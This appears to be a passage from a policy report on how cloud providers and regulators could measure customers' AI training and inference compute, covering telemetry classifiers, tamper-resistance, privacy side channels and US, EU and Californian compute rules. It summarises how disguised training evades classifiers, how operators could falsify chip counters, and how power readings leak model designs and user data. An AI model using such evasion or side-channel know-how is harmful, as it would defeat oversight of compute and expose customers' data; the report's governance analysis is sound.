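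Weight updates took 27% of the accelerator-hours in INTELLECT-3's reinforcement learning. With Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the classifier's estimate would be 29%, and the correction would bring it back to 27%. That would accurately measure the time spent on weight updates, but it would leave out the other 73% of the hours, which also went to developing the model.

Two features of rollouts might confuse a classifier. The first is the regular arrival of new weights, which could look like part of a training cycle. At INTELLECT-3's interval of about 25 minutes, an update would affect one in 50 windows of 30 seconds. Even if the classifier labelled every such window as training, this would add only about 2% of the generating machines' time to the training total. The second is the idle time while the longest answers finish. Rahman and Tajdari labelled idle chips as neither training nor inference,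 so some rollout hours could end up in that category.

When reinforcement learning uses the same chips for training and inference, the correct label changes during the run. In the 185-second step that Iso and colleagues measured, everything other than inference, including the update, took only about 33 seconds, so a 30-second window would often contain parts of two phases. Five-second windows would fit the phases better, and they were almost as accurate in Rahman and Tajdari's tests. A majority vote over the whole job would classify it as inference, because generation takes up most of the time.

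None of the disguised runs in Rahman and Tajdari's data that alternated training updates with inference were reinforcement learning, but some are the closest runs to it in the data. A classifier fitted only on ordinary jobs detected 52% to 60% of the training in these runs. After it was fitted on other disguises, but not the one being tested, it detected 100% of the training under one disguise and an average of 87% under another. These results suggest that a provider would need labelled examples of mixed jobs to classify them well.

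Labelled examples would help less with machines that only generate rollouts. The classifier would have to rely on differences in load, which could disappear if a developer generated rollouts on spare serving chips. A useful test would run the same model on the same machines, first to serve many users and then to generate rollouts for reinforcement learning, and measure how often a classifier confused the two.

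## Whether the measurements can be trusted and what they disclose

A cloud provider can generally trust chip readings that its own software collects. It has less reason to trust readings from a server whose software the customer controls. A regulator that does not trust the provider needs evidence the provider does not control. How much the readings disclose depends mainly on how detailed they are. A monthly total of training hours reveals little, but frequent power readings can reveal the design of a customer's model and sometimes facts about its users.

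### Who could alter the readings

The accuracy figures in the previous section assume that nobody has tampered with the counters. Whether that is a safe assumption depends on who controls the machine.

An ordinary cloud customer rents virtual machines or uses a managed service. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari assume that such a customer controls its own programs but not the host's operating system, the hypervisor or the hardware. The customer can therefore affect the provider's readings only by changing what the chips do. If the provider collects its readings through a program inside the customer's virtual machine, however, the customer could alter the readings themselves.

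A tenant that rents bare-metal servers could switch off the program that reads the counters or make it return false values. The provider can compare the readings with its own power and network meters. Rahman and Tajdari did a small version of this, using a smart plug to check the power that a desktop GPU reported during 49 workloads. A meter on a server rack would expose readings that did not match the electricity used, but it would miss false readings that did match.

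A regulator that doubts the provider faces a harder problem, because the provider controls the servers, the meters and the billing records. A provider might understate a customer's compute if stricter checks could drive the customer away.

| Situation | Who controls the chip readings | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Provider measures an ordinary tenant | Provider | Not needed by the provider |
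| Tenant controls the whole machine | Tenant | The provider's power meters, network equipment and billing records |
| Regulator doubts the provider | Provider | Devices the regulator installs, or protections built into the chips |

In customer due diligence, a provider normally measures an ordinary tenant. But some customers closest to a threshold may rent bare metal, where the provider cannot rely on the chip readings. The regulator's problem arises when a government audits providers or verifies a treaty.

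### Measuring a chip from outside

An external sensor does not rely on software that the tenant or provider controls. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe, which senses the magnetic field that a current produces, around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took about 10 million readings a second.

The dataset contains 930 traces of five seconds each. Of these, 680 came from seventeen language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each recorded ten times running inference and ten times running each of three kinds of training. The remaining 250 came from 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. A classifier first separated AI from other work, then training from inference.

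The classifier was 97% accurate on models absent from its training data, compared with 55% for labelling every trace as training. Its macro-averaged F1 score was 0.955 out of 1. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro-averaging gives training, inference and other work equal weight even though their numbers of traces differ.

Training is easy to recognise mainly because of the optimizer update, which inference lacks. During the forward and backward passes, the chip does heavy arithmetic and its power draw is fairly steady. During the update, the chip reads each weight with its gradient and running averages, does a few operations and writes the results back. Memory speed limits this work, so the arithmetic units are mostly idle and power draw briefly drops.

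In the earlier example of a model with 16 gigabytes of weights, the chip has to read about 96 gigabytes during the drop, including gradients and running averages. An H200 can read about 4.8 terabytes a second, so reading alone might make the drop last around 20 milliseconds. A counter sampled once a second would usually miss a drop that short, but a fast probe can record its shape.

The test was demanding in one respect, because the inference traces used the same models and batch sizes as the training traces. But the inference traces covered only prompt processing, not token generation, which takes up much of the time in ordinary serving. All the recordings came from a single chip.

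Later work suggests that the 97% may not carry over to other conditions. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson ran new recordings from an H200 through two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One misclassified 2.4% of the prompt-processing windows as training, and the other misclassified all of them. Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters and his equipment sampled more slowly, which may explain part of the difference.

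Classifiers also detect less training when someone disguises it. On the hardest disguises that their classifiers had not seen before, Rahman and Tajdari detected 43% to 87% of cases, and Gargiulo and Kulp detected 48% to 88%.

Kimpson's own detector, which learns only from recordings of the declared work, raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of that work. When the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI, the alarm was on 99.8% of the time, so an alarm shows only that the chip is doing something undeclared. It would give a cloud provider reason to question the customer, but it would not be evidence of training.

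The detector also depends on a good reference recording of the declared work. If the reference omits a type of work, the inspector will usually notice the repeated false alarms, but if it accidentally includes training, the detector can miss later training without any sign of a fault. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several days and later test the detector with known training. In a rough check, the detector flagged on average 29% of ordinary token generation from other days when its references came from a single day.

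Probes would be expensive on a large cluster. Kimpson did not test one probe on several GPUs, so the 32,500-chip training run in the earlier example might need 32,500 probes. A power meter for the whole building would be cheaper, and the operator would not have to control it. The meter simulated in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* caught nearly all openly run training, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It classified power use in five-minute windows, so an inspector who treated each window separately would get about three false alarms a day.

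### Testing an untrusted chip with puzzles

If neither the server nor the chip can be trusted, an inspector can give the chip a task and time the answer, because a chip that is busy with other work answers more slowly. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues built four such tests, described in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026).

Three of the tests occupy different parts of the chip's processor:

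- a search for a number that gives a particular result in a memory-intensive calculation
- long chains of calculations in which each step needs the previous result
- multiplications of large matrices, which use the same arithmetic units as most AI work

The fourth test checks whether the chip's memory is free. The inspector fills part of it with random data, then asks at an unpredictable time for a calculation that needs those data. If someone has moved the data to the server's slower main memory to make room for a model, the answer arrives late. On an H100 with 60 gigabytes of test data, the delay was more than 350 milliseconds. When Monfared and colleagues ran a 72-billion-parameter model on the same chip, it pushed some of the test data out of the chip's memory and delayed the answer.

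These tests can indicate whether a chip is busy, but not whether it is training. Monfared and colleagues ran no AI workloads other than inference alongside the tests, and they did not calculate false-positive or false-negative rates. The method might help an inspector check a claim that chips were idle, but it could not divide the busy hours between serving and development.

The three processor tests ran continuously, drew extra power and slowed the customer's model. The memory test barely affected speed, but it reserved 60 gigabytes of the chip's memory. Few customers would give up that much of an H100's 80 gigabytes, and a provider that trusts its own billing records has little reason to ask them to.

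### What trustworthy readings need

Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that a regulator would need before relying on counters in machines that someone else controls:

- **Protected counters.** The monitoring program has to read values that the machine's operator cannot change.
- **Signed transmission.** The chip should sign each reading with a key stored in its hardware. The inspector can then detect false readings, and old readings that someone has sent again.
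- **Verified monitoring software.** The machine has to prove that it is running the approved program and classifier, not altered versions that label everything as inference.

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs already have part of this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how a GPU proves its identity with a secret key fixed in the hardware. The GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware, the permanent software that runs the chip, to create a second key. It then produces a report with 64 records, each containing a digital fingerprint of a component such as a piece of firmware. If a fingerprint differs from the expected value, the inspector knows that the chip is not in its approved state.

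A chip's attestation report can show that the chip is genuine and runs approved firmware, but it does not record how the chip was used during the month. According to Monfared and colleagues, even the H100 has no sealed log of its use, and someone with full control of the server can reset or falsify its counters. They also cite cheap physical attacks on the secure mode that protects customers' data on these chips. Nvidia does not claim that this mode can withstand advanced physical attacks.

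Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, not impossible. Nuclear inspectors use a similar standard when they seal equipment, since someone can break a seal but the inspectors will see the damage. Ansari also cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop dedicated governance features, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread.

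A provider that measures ordinary tenants does not need to wait for dedicated chips, because normal security and occasional audits may be enough. Such chips matter most when the regulator doubts the provider.

### What the readings disclose

The nine counters in Rahman and Tajdari's classifier do not record the customer's code or data, including prompts, answers and model weights, but the readings can still be commercially sensitive. They show when a company starts a large job and how its chip use changes through the day. Memory use may also hint at a model's size.

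Measurements can also reveal more detailed information, such as a model's design. *Energon* (2025) used power and temperature readings to work out the design of transformer models, the type behind most chatbots, and then built substitute models that behaved similarly. Users could read these sensors without special privileges, through the same Nvidia interface that Rahman and Tajdari used. The study suggests restricting the readings to administrators. This would protect customers from one another while still letting the provider, which is normally the administrator, monitor them.

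Detailed performance counters can reveal even more. In a mixture-of-experts model, the text determines which parts of the model, called experts, process each token. *MoEcho* (2025) used Nvidia's Nsight tools to measure how much work each expert did, and a separate timing method to find the order in which the experts ran. The order reveals more about the text than the amount of work does, and the researchers used it to reconstruct some of the content a model generated. A provider that used Nsight Compute to estimate model size, as described in the previous section, would therefore have to protect the measurements almost as carefully as the customer's data.

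Power readings alone can also leak a user's information, though the signal is weaker. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a model that compresses earlier parts of a conversation into a fixed-size memory. This memory influences which experts run during later requests, and so how long the chip works. Using an account without administrator rights, they read the power draw of the entire GPU every 20 milliseconds while the model ran in a separate partition.

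Fu and colleagues used these readings to estimate the ages of 60 invented people whose written comments the model had processed. The average error was 9.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the typical age. In a more controlled version of the experiment, the error fell to 7.8 years. The method required repeated requests to each person's session and careful calibration, neither of which a provider's routine monitoring would involve.

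The leak is modest, but Fu and colleagues conclude that cloud operators should treat whole-GPU power readings as customer data when several customers share a chip. They report that Nvidia responded to *Energon* by recommending that operators disable telemetry on partitioned GPUs and in confidential computing, the secure mode described above. A provider that followed this advice would have to rely on billing data or external meters for those customers.

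Collecting less detail reduces the risk and may lower accuracy only slightly. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced their sampling rate by a factor of 256, to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy fell from 96.6% to 94.6%. Their classifier also needed only 30 summary numbers from each five-second trace, which contained about 50 million readings at the full sampling rate. A monitor could calculate those numbers on the spot and delete the trace. Slower sampling does not make a trace harmless, however, since Fu and colleagues used only 50 readings a second.

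### Reporting totals instead of readings

Due diligence tiers require only a customer's total for the period, divided into categories if some kinds of work count differently. In the earlier billing example, the customer used 2 million accelerator-hours in a month. Nine counters on each accelerator, sampled once a second, would produce about 65 billion readings. If the customer's declaration was correct, the provider could reduce those readings to two figures, 840,000 hours of training and 1.16 million hours of serving.

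The provider's own systems would classify each window of readings, add it to a running total, and then delete the readings. The totals would not show when a training run started or how demand changed through the day. They should include a category for unclassified hours, because forcing every hour into training or serving would hide the classifier's uncertainty.

Monthly totals can still reveal a customer's business plans. A sharp rise in training hours could suggest that a company is preparing a new model, and that information is especially sensitive when the provider also develops models, as Google and Amazon do. The provider could let only the staff who carry out customer checks see the totals, and tell the regulator only which tier the customer is in.

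Deleting the readings makes mistakes harder to correct, because neither the customer nor a regulator can check the classification afterwards. A compromise would be to keep a small random sample for a few months, with the summary numbers and the classifier's result for each window. That would be enough to measure error rates, but not to reconstruct the customer's activity in detail.

Contracts and privacy law also affect what a provider can do with its operating records. Using them to decide how thoroughly to check a customer is a new purpose, so the contract should state that purpose, who receives the results and how long the provider keeps the readings.

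In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect personal data only for specified purposes, and no more than those purposes need. It also generally requires a cloud provider that handles personal data on a customer's behalf to follow the customer's instructions. A company's monthly accelerator-hours do not normally concern an identifiable person, but detailed power traces might if someone can use them to estimate facts about individual users.

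## What existing and proposed rules count

The US now ties checks on cloud customers to an amount of computing, which it measures by the capacity of the chips that certain foreign companies can use, whether for training or inference. Laws in the EU, California and New York count training compute, but they impose duties on developers, not cloud providers. An earlier US proposal would have made cloud providers report training by foreign customers, but President Trump has since rescinded the order behind that requirement.

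### Rules triggered by training

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to tell the US government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. They also had to report how they protected the finished weights and what their safety tests found. Serving a model to more users did not trigger any of these duties.

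The order also required companies to report any cluster with a theoretical peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, if its machines were in one data centre and connected by a fast network. That is about 101,000 H100 chips at their 16-bit peak speed, or half as many at their 8-bit peak. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at the threshold would perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. The order described this as capacity for training AI, although the same chips could run inference.

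A third provision of the order covered cloud providers. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that US providers report any transaction with a foreign customer that "could result in the training" of a large model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. Providers would also have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however little computing the customer used.

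Because of the word "could", a provider has to determine whether the rented chips would be enough to train a model. It can calculate this, even though it rarely knows whether a customer will train one. The calculation gives the same answer for both companies in the earlier example, each with 32,500 H100s for 90 days, so the provider would have to report the serving company too, unless it had good grounds for ruling out training. A trigger worded this way is meant to find training, but it depends mostly on capacity, much like the upper bound that Heim and colleagues recommend.

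Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. That ended the developers' reporting duty and removed the basis for requiring cloud providers to report training. The identity checks rested mainly on a separate order from January 2021, which the rescission did not affect. The Commerce Department does not appear to have finalized either part of the proposal.

California came close to adopting a two-step test. Under SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, operators of large computing clusters would have had to check any customer that used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill. The operator would have recorded the customer's identity and business purpose, then assessed whether the customer intended to train such a model. A company using that much computing to serve models would therefore have gone through the identity check before the question of training came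 up. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

### Laws that add up a model's training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A recital (an explanatory passage at the front of the Act) includes in this total all computation meant to improve the model before release, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 take the same approach.

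The EU total therefore depends on what the computation was for, not on whether it changed any weights. By that reasoning, rollouts count even though generating them is inference. Serving and tests that only measure a finished model do not count.

Synthetic data can determine whether a model exceeds the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the 6 × *N* × *D* rule, this takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold. If a model of the same size generated 5 trillion of those tokens, generating them took another 10²⁴ FLOP, which brings the total to 10²⁵.

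Rollouts would take much longer to have the same effect. One step in the earlier reinforcement-learning example took 5.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP with generation included and 3.9 × 10¹⁹ for the update alone. Starting from 9 × 10²⁴, the developer would reach 10²⁵ after about 19,000 steps if rollouts count and 25,000 if they do not. Runs often last only hundreds of steps, so whether rollouts count would seldom matter for a model of this kind. It would matter more for a developer that spent a large part of its compute on reinforcement learning and discarded many answers.

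California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. "Reinforcement learning" most naturally includes rollouts, because updates require them, but the definition does not mention them separately. It does not mention synthetic data either, so a developer in California has less guidance than one in the EU on whether to count the compute used to generate its training text. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely follows California's definition and takes effect in January 2027.

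All three laws leave counting compute to the developer, which knows its own models and training runs. A cloud company has to count compute only if it develops models itself, as Google does.

### The 12 million TPP threshold

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS runs US export controls within the Commerce Department. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced US chips, but they appeared free to rent them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers, according to an analysis in the National Law Review (2026).

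Section 744.24 of the export regulations now requires a licence to supply advanced chips or servers to certain data centres outside the US. The supplier needs one if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The 22 embargoed countries include China, Russia and Iran. Companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places also count. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that the data centre provides or will provide such access.

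Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. An H100 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. It performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP stays the same. An operator therefore needs to know which number format a customer uses to estimate FLOP, but not to calculate TPP.

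Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips in a group. The National Law Review analysis works out how many chips it takes to exceed 12 million:

| Chip | TPP | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The threshold, equivalent to 758 H100s, is low by the standards of earlier rules. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and BIS never enforced, would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, a year without a licence. The cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110 was about 133 times as high as the new one, measured at the H100's 16-bit speed. In guidance from May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. At 700 watts each, 758 H100s draw about half a megawatt, not counting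 the rest of the servers and the cooling.

To compare the threshold with one in FLOP, it is necessary to assume a period and a utilisation. The formula from the first section gives, for one year at 40%:

**758 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP**

That is 6.6 million accelerator-hours. The compute performed falls just short of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and is less than a tenth of 10²⁶ FLOP, which the same chips would take more than ten years to reach. It would still be enough to train the model in the synthetic data example, which has 100 billion active parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. If the chips served users at 10% utilisation instead, they would perform only 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the year, but their aggregate TPP would be the same.

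Smaller jobs can fit below the threshold. Prime Intellect's reinforcement learning for INTELLECT-3 used 480 H200s, which comes to 7.6 million TPP.

The threshold measures capacity at a given time, not use over a period. The trigger has no stated minimum duration, so read literally it would cover access to 758 H100s for a single day, or about 18,000 accelerator-hours. A company with 757 H100s for a year would stay below the threshold while using 6.6 million accelerator-hours. Under a running total, by contrast, even a small cluster would eventually pass any threshold.

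This changes the result for the Chinese developer MiniMax, which passed 10²⁶ FLOP in the earlier estimate only if serving counted. Its estimated chip-hours, spread evenly over the nine months, equal about 9,600 chips for development and 2,600 for serving. If these chips had the H100's TPP and were all rented from one data centre outside the US, the serving chips alone would provide 41 million TPP, more than three times the threshold.

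### How the rule treats training, serving and recommender systems

The stated aim of the remote access rule is to stop training. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes that it will make it harder for companies headquartered in the listed countries to train advanced "SI" models, short for "Super Intelligence", its term for AI. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the dangers BIS had in mind: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and shifts in the military balance.

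The trigger is broader than that aim because its conditions concern the hardware, the data centre, the customer and the supplier's knowledge, not whether the chips train a model or run one. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia exceeds the threshold whether it uses them for pre-training or to answer customers' questions.

The rule's preamble mentions training and serving together when it explains what providing compute "for" a covered company means. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the licence requirement can apply even when the direct customer is from an unlisted country, if that customer trains models for a covered company, takes part in training them or provides models to it.

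"Participating in the training" seems broad enough to include generating rollouts. An inference host that generated them for a Chinese developer, as Fireworks did for Cursor, would be participating in training even though its own chips never updated the model's weights. "Providing" models includes ordinary serving. The preamble names the two activities separately but attaches the same consequence to both.

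The only exclusion based on what the chips do is for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies. BIS excluded them because it did not think they posed the same threat to national security. Recommender systems also have to be trained, and the exclusion is defined by what the system is for, so it does not separate training from inference.

The exclusion covers only tools that are "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content, according to the definition quoted by Holland & Knight. The definition leaves out systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) interprets this as disqualifying any system that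 incorporates a generative model. An online shop that added automatically written product summaries to its ranking system could therefore lose the exclusion.

A supplier that relies on the exclusion has to file a report with BIS, so someone must establish what the customer runs. Billing records cannot show that the chips are used only to recommend products, and neither can the classifiers described earlier, which separate training from other work. The operator would probably need a declaration from the customer and some way to check it.

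### Whose use the operator has to add up

Under a note to section 744.24, BIS expects a supplier to obtain information on the data centre's own know-your-customer checks, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the restricted use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that BIS expects suppliers to keep records of these checks.

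The duty continues after delivery. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a new transfer, even if the chips stay in the same rack. An operator in Singapore that rents 1,000 H100s to a Japanese company therefore needs a licence to rent them later to a Chinese one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers that ship without a licence have to warn buyers about this requirement.

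Data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of compute to covered companies must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) gives the deadline as 17 February 2027 and notes that filing an application by then is not enough. The rule does not define "significant volume", though A&O Shearman think it reasonable to expect it to mean more than 12 million TPP.

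It is also unclear whether different customers' compute should be added together. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s from the same data centre. Each has access to 6.3 million TPP, but together they have 12.7 million. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes BIS as counting the access that covered companies receive at a data centre, which suggests using the combined figure. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the rule leaves the question open.

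The rule adds up capacity across linked data centres, so splitting the chips between sites may not keep a customer below the threshold. Linked data centres share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. The links can be digital, so the buildings need not be close together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute for covered customers from the rest.

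Reinforcement learning across several regions could be hard to classify. The sites in the Composer 2 arrangement worked on one training run but passed weights through cloud storage, so it is debatable whether they balanced workloads or shared resources as the definition means those terms. If they did not, a developer could rent 500 H100s at each of two such sites and stay below 12 million TPP at both.

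Intermediaries make the total even harder to calculate. Suppose a US inference host rents 5,000 H100s in Japan, and Chinese companies send a fifth of the prompts. One could attribute a fifth of the capacity to those companies, which is 1,000 chips, or 15.8 million TPP. But any of their prompts may run on any chip, so one could also argue that they have access to all 5,000. If they sent only a tenth of the prompts, the first method would give 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold, while the second would still put them far above it.

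The operator of the data centre in Japan would not normally see who sent the prompts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to need information about their customers' customers, and perhaps new contract terms to get it. More detailed telemetry would not help here, because it would show what kind of calculation the chips perform, while the operator needs to know who benefits from the inference.

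### US data centres and the test of primary use

The remote access rule does not apply to chips in the United States. According to the first National Law Review analysis, section 744.24 restricts exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and a chip installed in a US data centre has not left the country. A Chinese company could therefore rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering the rule. The January 2024 proposal covered US cloud providers, so its reporting requirement for training would have applied to such a customer.

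BIS also relies on an older provision, section 744.23(a)(3), which since 2023 has restricted supplying advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in a listed country. BIS now maintains that this restriction always covered chips in a third country if such a company was their exclusive or primary remote user. It defines a primary user as one using more than 50% of the data centre's total compute, and advises companies that broke the restriction to disclose the violation.

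A share of a data centre can give a different answer from a fixed amount of capacity:

| Chinese customer's H100s | H100s in the data centre | Share | Aggregate TPP | Exceeds 50% | Exceeds 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 900 | 56% | 7.9 million | Yes | No |
| 5,000 | 20,000 | 25% | 79 million | No | Yes |

The phrase "total compute" could refer to chips, accelerator-hours or FLOP. If the customer with 500 of the 900 chips left them idle half the time while all the other chips ran around the clock, it would have 56% of the chips but only 38% of the busy accelerator-hours. As earlier sections showed, its share of FLOP could differ from both. Like the TPP threshold, this test does not depend on whether the customer trains models or serves them.

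The older provision and the new rule both face legal doubts. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access. Congress has not passed the bill, and WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the new rule. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. The new rule is interim and open for comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS could still change the threshold or the method of adding up capacity.

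### Customer screening as a condition of a chip licence

A separate rule from January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), covers chips that go to China itself. The bureau had normally refused licence applications for certain chips bound for China and Macau, and it now decides them case by case.

One condition in the Federal Register text requires the company receiving the chips to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent remote access by unauthorised parties, such as those barred under other parts of the export rules. Another condition caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of the volume sold for use in the United States.

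The screening condition concerns who uses the chips and has no compute threshold for individual customers. A barred party that rented one chip for an hour would be a problem, whether it trained a model or ran one. An operator could meet this condition without calculating anyone's compute total, but it would have to check small customers as well as large ones.

### What a provider has to know under each trigger

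The triggers differ mainly in whether the provider needs facts about the hardware, the customer or the work.

| Trigger | Example | What the provider needs to know | Must it separate training from inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible large training run | January 2024 US proposal | Whether the customer is foreign, what it rented and for how long, and any signs of what it plans | Only to rule out training |
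| A model's cumulative training compute | EU, California and New York laws | Nothing, because the duty is the developer's | The developer must, and it must also decide which inference to include |
| Capacity available to certain companies | Remote access rule | Number and type of chips, customers' headquarters, parents and owners, and who uses the compute through intermediaries | No, but it must identify recommender systems if the supplier claims the exclusion |
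| Majority share of a data centre | BIS's reading of the 2023 provision | The customer's identity and its share of all compute | No |
| Any access by a barred party | January 2026 licence condition | Who every user is | No |

A capacity trigger requires the provider to know much less about the work, as the earlier billing example shows. The customer's bill was consistent with a training share anywhere from 6% to 91%. But if the customer were a Chinese company and the data centre were outside the US, the operator would know from the order alone that the customer was above the threshold, because its dedicated cluster of 2,000 H100s provides 31.7 million TPP. A narrower estimate of the training share would not change the result.

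Under the January 2024 proposal, the operator would have started from the same order but would also have needed to know the length of the contract. At the earlier upper estimate of 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training a month, the customer would take more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. An operator with a one-month contract could reasonably conclude that the rental would not result in a training run of that size. With a four-year contract, the operator would need evidence about the customer's work to rule out such a run.

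To check a developer's figure under the EU law, the provider would need far more information than it has. It could measure the hours spent on weight updates and might recognise rollouts that fed a training cluster on its own network. It would still need to know which hours went to which model, whether generated text became training data months later, and what the developer ran elsewhere. Only the developer's records could connect all of that to one model.

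## Whether due diligence tiers should count inference

Due diligence tiers should probably start from all the compute a customer rents, then let the customer move to a lighter tier by showing that it uses most of that compute to serve users. Counting only weight updates would miss some developers that rely on reinforcement learning, while counting everything without exception would put many companies that build no models through the full checks. Which error matters more depends on whether the checks are meant to find people who build powerful models or people who could do harm by running them.

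### The case for leaving inference out

Egan and Heim designed their scheme to show the government who was developing the most capable models, and checking companies that only run finished models does not help with that. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a related reason not to add inference to the compute thresholds for models. Those thresholds are meant to separate dangerous models from harmless ones, but inference compute, unlike training compute, depends on who is using the model. The same model could fall below a combined threshold when one company uses it to answer short questions, and above it when another has it work on one problem for days.

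That objection is weaker against tiers for cloud customers. A tier classifies customers rather than models, and a customer's total depends on what the customer does even if the total includes only training. Counting inference in the total would not create doubt about which models a law covers.

Companies that serve models could also fill the top tier. Suppose the tier starts at 4 million accelerator-hours a year. An inference host that keeps 457 accelerators running all year would be in it every year, while a developer might reach it only in years when it trains a large model. The provider's staff could then spend most of their time on companies that have never trained a large model.

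Some of those checks would be inexpensive. For an established company, the provider can find most owners and directors in public records, and the second year's check is mainly an update. The checks would be a heavier burden for a new host with no compliance staff.

Leaving inference out of the total can require more intrusive monitoring than counting it. A provider that counts all accelerator-hours can take them from the bill, but one that excludes inference has to find out which hours were inference, from telemetry, declarations or the customer's records. *Beyond Training* points out that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring a training run does, but a provider doesn't need to see any queries to count accelerator-hours.

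Tiers that count inference may also be easy to evade. In a later report, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) expects know-your-customer rules to become less effective as inference grows, because more companies can supply the computing for it. A host with 457 accelerators could rent half from each of two providers and lose little. Someone pre-training a model would usually lose more by splitting the work, because the chips have to exchange gradients.

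Excluding inference would not solve this problem, since developers can split rollouts between providers just as easily. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers share information in a way that protects customers' privacy, so they can detect training runs that a customer has divided among them. Providers could use the same arrangement to add up a customer's inference hours.

### How much inference adds to a model's abilities

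One argument for counting inference is that it can partly replace training. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "non-model gains" for improvements in an AI system's capabilities that do not come from a better base model. Some of these gains come from spending more compute on each task. A model can reason for longer before it answers, or it can produce many answers and combine them or choose the best. Other gains come from better software around the model, or from access to restricted assets such as classified data.

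If extra inference lets a small model match a large one, a rule based only on training compute will overlook some capable systems. Goemans and colleagues cite two results from 2025:

- Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini at its high setting. The researchers used recursive self-aggregation, a method in which the model repeatedly combines its own draft answers into better ones.
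- DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

The Qwen result is better evidence for the effect of inference because the method changes how the model runs without changing its weights. The DeepSeek result comes from comparing two models with different training, which could explain part of the difference.

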